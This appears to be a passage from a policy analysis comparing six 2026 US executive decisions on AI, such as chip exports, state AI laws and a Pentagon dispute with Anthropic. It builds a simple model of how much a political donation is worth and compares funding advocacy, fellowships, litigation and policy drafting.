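Six cases are too few for the statistical methods used in the tariff and lobbying studies. Comparing them is still useful because the decisions differed in speed, secrecy and the kind of outsider who had influence.

| Case | Who decided | Days it took | What was public | Who had influence, and how | What later checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
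| Chip sales to China | Trump, through the Commerce Department | 243, from the H20 restriction to the H200 announcement | The announcement and the rule; some licence files, much later | Jensen Huang, in meetings with Trump | Beijing's limits on purchases; House investigations; pending bills |
| State AI laws | Trump, after Congress declined to act | 163, from the Senate's vote against a moratorium to the order | The full order | Probably David Sacks, as Trump's adviser | States kept legislating; Congress did not preempt them |
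| Pentagon and Anthropic | Defense Secretary Hegseth, with Trump | 53, from the contract memorandum to the designation | Social media posts; letters and emails once Anthropic sued | No outsider, as far as anyone knows | One court ruled against the Pentagon, another for it |
| Testing order and accord | Trump; the NSA sets the threshold | About 60, from the Mythos announcement to the order | Both texts, but not the tests, threshold or framework | Sacks, by phone; companies, by reviewing drafts | Nothing yet; a lawsuit over the framework |
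| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | 1, from Amazon's warning to the letter | The letters, but not the government's evidence | Andy Jassy, by reporting a flaw; later Anthropic's engineers, by fixing it | Commerce reversed itself after 18 days |
| US-China talks | Trump and Xi | 133, from the Beijing summit to the announced dialogue | A few sentences in official statements | Perhaps scholars, through unofficial dialogues | Nothing yet |

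### Patterns and exceptions

A president or a cabinet secretary made all six decisions without a vote in Congress. This is partly because the cases were chosen to illustrate a shift away from Congress. All six also happened under one American president.

Speed kept Congress out of only one of the six decisions, the export order on Fable 5, which came too quickly for any legislature to act. The other five took longer than the 45 days in which Congress passed the PATRIOT Act. In those cases, the executive already had the power, or Congress had considered the question and failed to agree.

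Election spending was too slow to affect the first decision in any of the six cases. Even the decision on chips took only about eight months, half as long as Leading the Future's donors waited for a new Congress. But most of the disputes continued after the first decision. Congress is still negotiating over chip exports 20 months after the government restricted the H20, so members elected in November 2026 may still vote on them.

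The outsiders with influence usually had something that officials needed. Huang's chips were useful in trade talks, Jassy's staff had tested the model, and Anthropic's engineers could repair the safeguard. Nobody has shown that a donation produced any of the six decisions. But several people with access had also given money, and a favor in return would leave little evidence.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an exception, because Dario Amodei had months of direct access and still lost. He was asking the Pentagon to give up some control over its own operations, whereas Huang was asking for permission to sell a product, and the government got a share of the revenue. Access probably helps more when the official has to give up little to grant the request.

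Trump's order against state AI laws is also an exception, because it had little effect. The states do not get their lawmaking power from the president, and a year later most of their AI laws were still in force.

Most of the checks came after the decision, and few came from Congress. A late check can be enough if someone can undo the decision, as Commerce did when it let Fable 5 return. It helps much less once a chip has shipped or someone has copied a model's weights.

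### A simple model

Suppose a donor has $10 million to spend on influencing AI policy. A rough estimate of what the money is worth is:

value = stakes × the total, over all channels, of (share × reach × chance)

- **Stakes** are how much better the outcome would be, in the donor's own view, if the important decisions went the right way.
- **Share** is the fraction of important decisions made in a channel.
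- **Reach** is the change in the probability that a decision there goes the donor's way because of the $10 million.
- **Chance** is the probability that the decision comes after the money can take effect.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts combine. Legislatures make 70% of the important decisions in a slow world and 20% in a fast one, and the rest go through other channels. The $10 million has a reach of 1% in legislatures and 0.2% elsewhere. Because the money goes to elections, it takes 15 months to affect a legislature, but it affects the other channels immediately.

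The chance that money has time to work before a decision depends on how long the decision takes to arrive. The example assumes a constant hazard, meaning that a decision that has not yet come has the same chance of coming each month. If the median wait is *m* months and the money needs *d* months to work, the chance is 0.5^(*d/m*). For money that needs 15 months, the chance is 0.5^(15/60), or 0.84, if the median wait is five years, and 0.5^(15/12), or 0.42, if it is one year.

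| | Slow world | Fast world |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | 70% × 1% × 0.84 = 0.59% | 20% × 1% × 0.42 = 0.08% |
| Elsewhere | 30% × 0.2% × 1 = 0.06% | 80% × 0.2% × 1 = 0.16% |
| Total | 0.65% | 0.24% |
| Value if the stakes are $10 billion | $65 million | $24 million |

The donation is worth the same in both worlds only if the stakes are about 2.7 times as high in the fast one. The move away from legislatures alone would cut the total from 0.65% to 0.33%, and the shorter wait alone would cut it to 0.35%, so the two matter about equally.

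It is easy to imagine that the stakes are 2.7 times as high if progress is fast. Someone who fears that fast progress could end in catastrophe may think a good decision matters ten times as much in that case, and would then value the same donation almost four times as highly. Someone who mainly cares about how AI companies handle copyright might see no difference in the stakes.

The result depends most on reach outside legislatures, which is also the number with the least evidence behind it.

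| Reach elsewhere | Total, slow world | Total, fast world | How many times higher the stakes must be in the fast world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59% | 0.08% | 7.0 |
| 0.2% | 0.65% | 0.24% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.89% | 0.88% | 1.0 |
| 1.5% | 1.04% | 1.28% | 0.8 |

If money works about as well on the executive as on legislatures, fast progress hardly changes the donation's value. If it works better on the executive, at 1.5%, the donation is worth more in the fast world even when the stakes are equal. Money may work that well for a person who already knows the president, but most donors are probably much closer to the top of the table.

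### What donors could fund instead

People who want stricter AI rules were arguing over funding well before the 2026 elections. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued in his 2025 series *An Activist View of AI Governance* that donors had paid for too much research and too little advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio should be reversed. He believed researchers already understood the main problem, which is that AI companies profit from releasing models early while other people bear much of the risk. He thought the field lacked the political pressure to change those incentives.

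Green-Lowe responded to several arguments for waiting. He wrote that a serious bill would draw opposition whenever it was proposed, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and at least one of them would notice it. He also argued that people learn advocacy mostly by doing it, and that more money should raise a campaign's chance of success, even though any one campaign may fail through bad luck.

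In the model, Green-Lowe's proposal would increase reach in legislatures, but on his own timetable the rules could come too late. He thought a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might lead to working rules by October 2027, 29 months later. If the median wait for a decision is one year, the chance that it comes after those 29 months is only about 19%, compared with 72% if the median wait is five years. Green-Lowe concluded that advocates should start at once, which makes sense if a law will still matter when it arrives. A donor who expects the crucial decisions within a year would need something faster.

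An executive order is quicker, but Green-Lowe warned advocates to find supporters in both parties before seeking one. He thought Biden's 2023 order reduced catastrophic risk only a little, because a company could report alarming test results and release the model anyway. Further laws were still needed, and going around Congress made them harder to pass. Trump repealed the order 15 months after Biden signed it, which fits the warning.

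In the model, a one-party order increases reach in the executive branch, but only until the next president takes office, and it may reduce reach in Congress. Defenders of Biden's order can reply that Congress was unlikely to pass anything soon, and that a company that must report bad results has a reason to fix the problems behind them. Republican opposition to testing was also weaker than it looked, since Trump signed his own testing order in 2026. But he would not have signed it without Mythos, which advocates could not have planned on.

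**Expertise.** One alternative is to prepare the government to decide well later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently if it proves necessary. It emphasizes better information and ready-to-use legal authority, since nobody can reliably predict when AI will transform the economy. In the model, ready authority shortens the delay. Better information mainly makes a good decision more likely, whoever is lobbying, so it counts as reach only for a donor who wants well-informed decisions more than any particular policy.

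Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* warns against assuming that the executive branch will always house this expertise. It draws on engineering, where a good design keeps working when a part fails, as a plane can land after losing an engine. The warning seems reasonable, since the government's testing center reportedly had to stop publishing its assessments in June 2026. A donor could spread the risk by also paying for expertise in Congress, the states and universities.

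**Staff placement.** The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for people with technical knowledge to work in government. According to a notice Rutgers posted, its fellows work full time for one or two years in executive agencies, congressional offices or think tanks, and earn between $78,000 and somewhat more than $190,000 a year. Horizon has placed fellows in the White House, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. At $190,000 each, the $15 million that Public First spent on Alex Bores would have paid about 79 fellows for a year, not counting training and administration.

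Placing fellows could increase reach in several channels at once. If it takes a year to recruit, train and place a fellow, the $10 million would need a reach of about 0.5% in every channel to match the value of electoral money in the fast world. That is more than twice the reach electoral money has in the executive in this example, but half its reach in legislatures.

Nobody has measured the real figure. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which makes the case for funding the program, reports that every fellow so far had found a placement and that all who finished had stayed in policy or public service. It also says it is too early to judge the program's effect on their careers. An effect on government decisions would be even harder to see.

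A donor also cannot count on the fellows to push for the donor's policies. Horizon says its fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their views, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, but its headline shows that even a fairly balanced program can become a political target. Hegseth also complained about Anthropic's links to effective altruism.

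Congress has a comparable program, TechCongress. Its *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists 15 technologists in that year's group, including one on the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved three of the chip bills. Such an adviser may be the only person in a meeting who can explain how a chip reports its location, though one adviser will not settle a vote.

**Litigation.** A lawsuit starts after the decision, so the delay that weakens electoral money hardly applies. Anthropic got its first court order in 17 days. In the model, litigation adds to money's reach outside legislatures, but only for decisions a court can undo and people with the right to sue. A donor can pay for a lawyer or a friend-of-the-court brief but usually cannot choose the case.

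Losing in court can also make matters worse. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the court based its ruling on how Anthropic trains Claude, so the ruling is now a precedent against other developers that train limits into their models. ETV Bharat reports that the judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California case's conclusions. The Pentagon can therefore lose under one statute and keep using the other.

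Green-Lowe also urged researchers to write bills, orders and contract clauses that an official could use immediately. He listed eleven ideas that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out in enough detail. One was a US-China hotline for AI incidents. He asked who would staff it, which incidents it would cover, and how the operators would recognize a deepfake.

The two governments announced such a channel in September 2026, and the same questions were still open in November. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements also left out what would happen after an alert. Officials may have answered these questions privately. If they haven't, a good draft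 could still help them, and it would cost far less than a congressional campaign.

A finished draft reduces the delay almost to zero, but officials won't see it until someone with access takes it to them. Green-Lowe's critics also object that policy ideas vary enormously in value and some would do harm, so most should be dropped before anyone drafts them. That is a good reason to choose carefully, but a weaker reason not to draft the few ideas that most specialists already support.

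Drafting has a practical advantage for donors because American tax law limits how much a charity may lobby but lets it publish nonpartisan analysis that reaches a firm conclusion. Donors can also check some of the results, for example by counting how often official texts adopt a group's wording or judges cite its briefs.

### Where the model is weakest

The model adds up the channels as though they were separate, but in practice each affects the others. After the *New York Times* story on Huang, the Commerce Department tightened chip controls while House committees were investigating and negotiators were working on stricter bills. The White House had helped defeat the GAIN AI Act in Congress. The new Democratic majorities may increase congressional pressure on the executive. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the House progressive caucus, wants the majority to make protecting Americans from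 "AI billionaires" a top priority, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

If electing a friendly legislator also gives the donor some influence over the executive, electoral money is worth more than the example suggests. If the money adds 0.1 percentage points of reach in the other channels after the usual 15 months, the stakes in the fast world have to be about 2.4 times as high, instead of 2.7. The change is small because the added influence still arrives late.

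The 15-month delay may be an overestimate, because politicians can respond to money before an election. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, danieleth explains that the super PACs' advertisements are often about health care or inflation instead of AI, because they are meant to change politicians' incentives, not voters' views on AI. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal to donors, warned that his defeat would frighten other politicians away from AI regulation.

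If the threat worked within three months, the total in the fast world would rise from 0.24% to 0.33%. The evidence from 2026 gives this theory little support, since Bores lost and candidates kept running on AI regulation. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign finance, still expects the spending to "pay off once the new Congress takes office" in January, he told Scripps News in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

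Opponents spend money too. One donor told Transformer (*AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*) that the super PAC backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen's firm had motivated the gift, which was meant to counteract the industry's spending. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups that wanted lighter regulation had spent $22 million and groups that wanted stricter rules nearly $28 million. If a dollar has the same effect on either side, most of that $50 million canceled out. The two networks fought each other in several primaries, according to Miller and colleagues. Members they elect in different districts can also cancel each other's votes.

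Reach should therefore count only the effect that remains after opponents respond. If opponents offset half of the effect in legislatures, the total falls to 0.35% in the slow world and 0.20% in the fast one, so the stakes need to be only about 1.8 times as high in the fast world for a donation to be worth the same in both. The gap narrows because the donation loses value in both worlds, but more in the slow one. Companies can also compete for a president's attention, which would reduce reach outside legislatures too.

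Even very large donations can fail to win elections in a bad year. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). About half went to Republicans in Texas, where Miller and colleagues report that Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

The model also uses the same reach for a donor who wants to stop a law and one who wants to pass it. NDTV Profit points out that stopping or weakening a bill is much easier, because a bill has to get through both chambers and past the president. Reach in Congress may therefore be well above 1% for a donor who opposes new rules and well below 1% for one who wants them. The difference is probably smaller in the executive branch, where one person can issue an order or withdraw it. By moving decisions there, fast progress could help people who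 want stricter rules, if they can persuade that person.

That is a lot to assume, because money may not buy access. An average reach of 0.2% could mean that a few people have a reach of 5% and thousands have none. Huang's access came largely from Nvidia's importance, and Jassy was already talking to White House officials about something else. A donor may need years to build a similar relationship. If money also needs 15 months to work in the executive branch, the stakes in the fast world must be about 4.2 times as high. If it never works there, they must be 7 times as high.

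A donor without access can still fund some of the work that made officials listen in 2026, such as testing models or finding flaws in safeguards. Amazon and Anthropic used their own staff for this work. An independent laboratory would need the companies' permission to test unreleased models.
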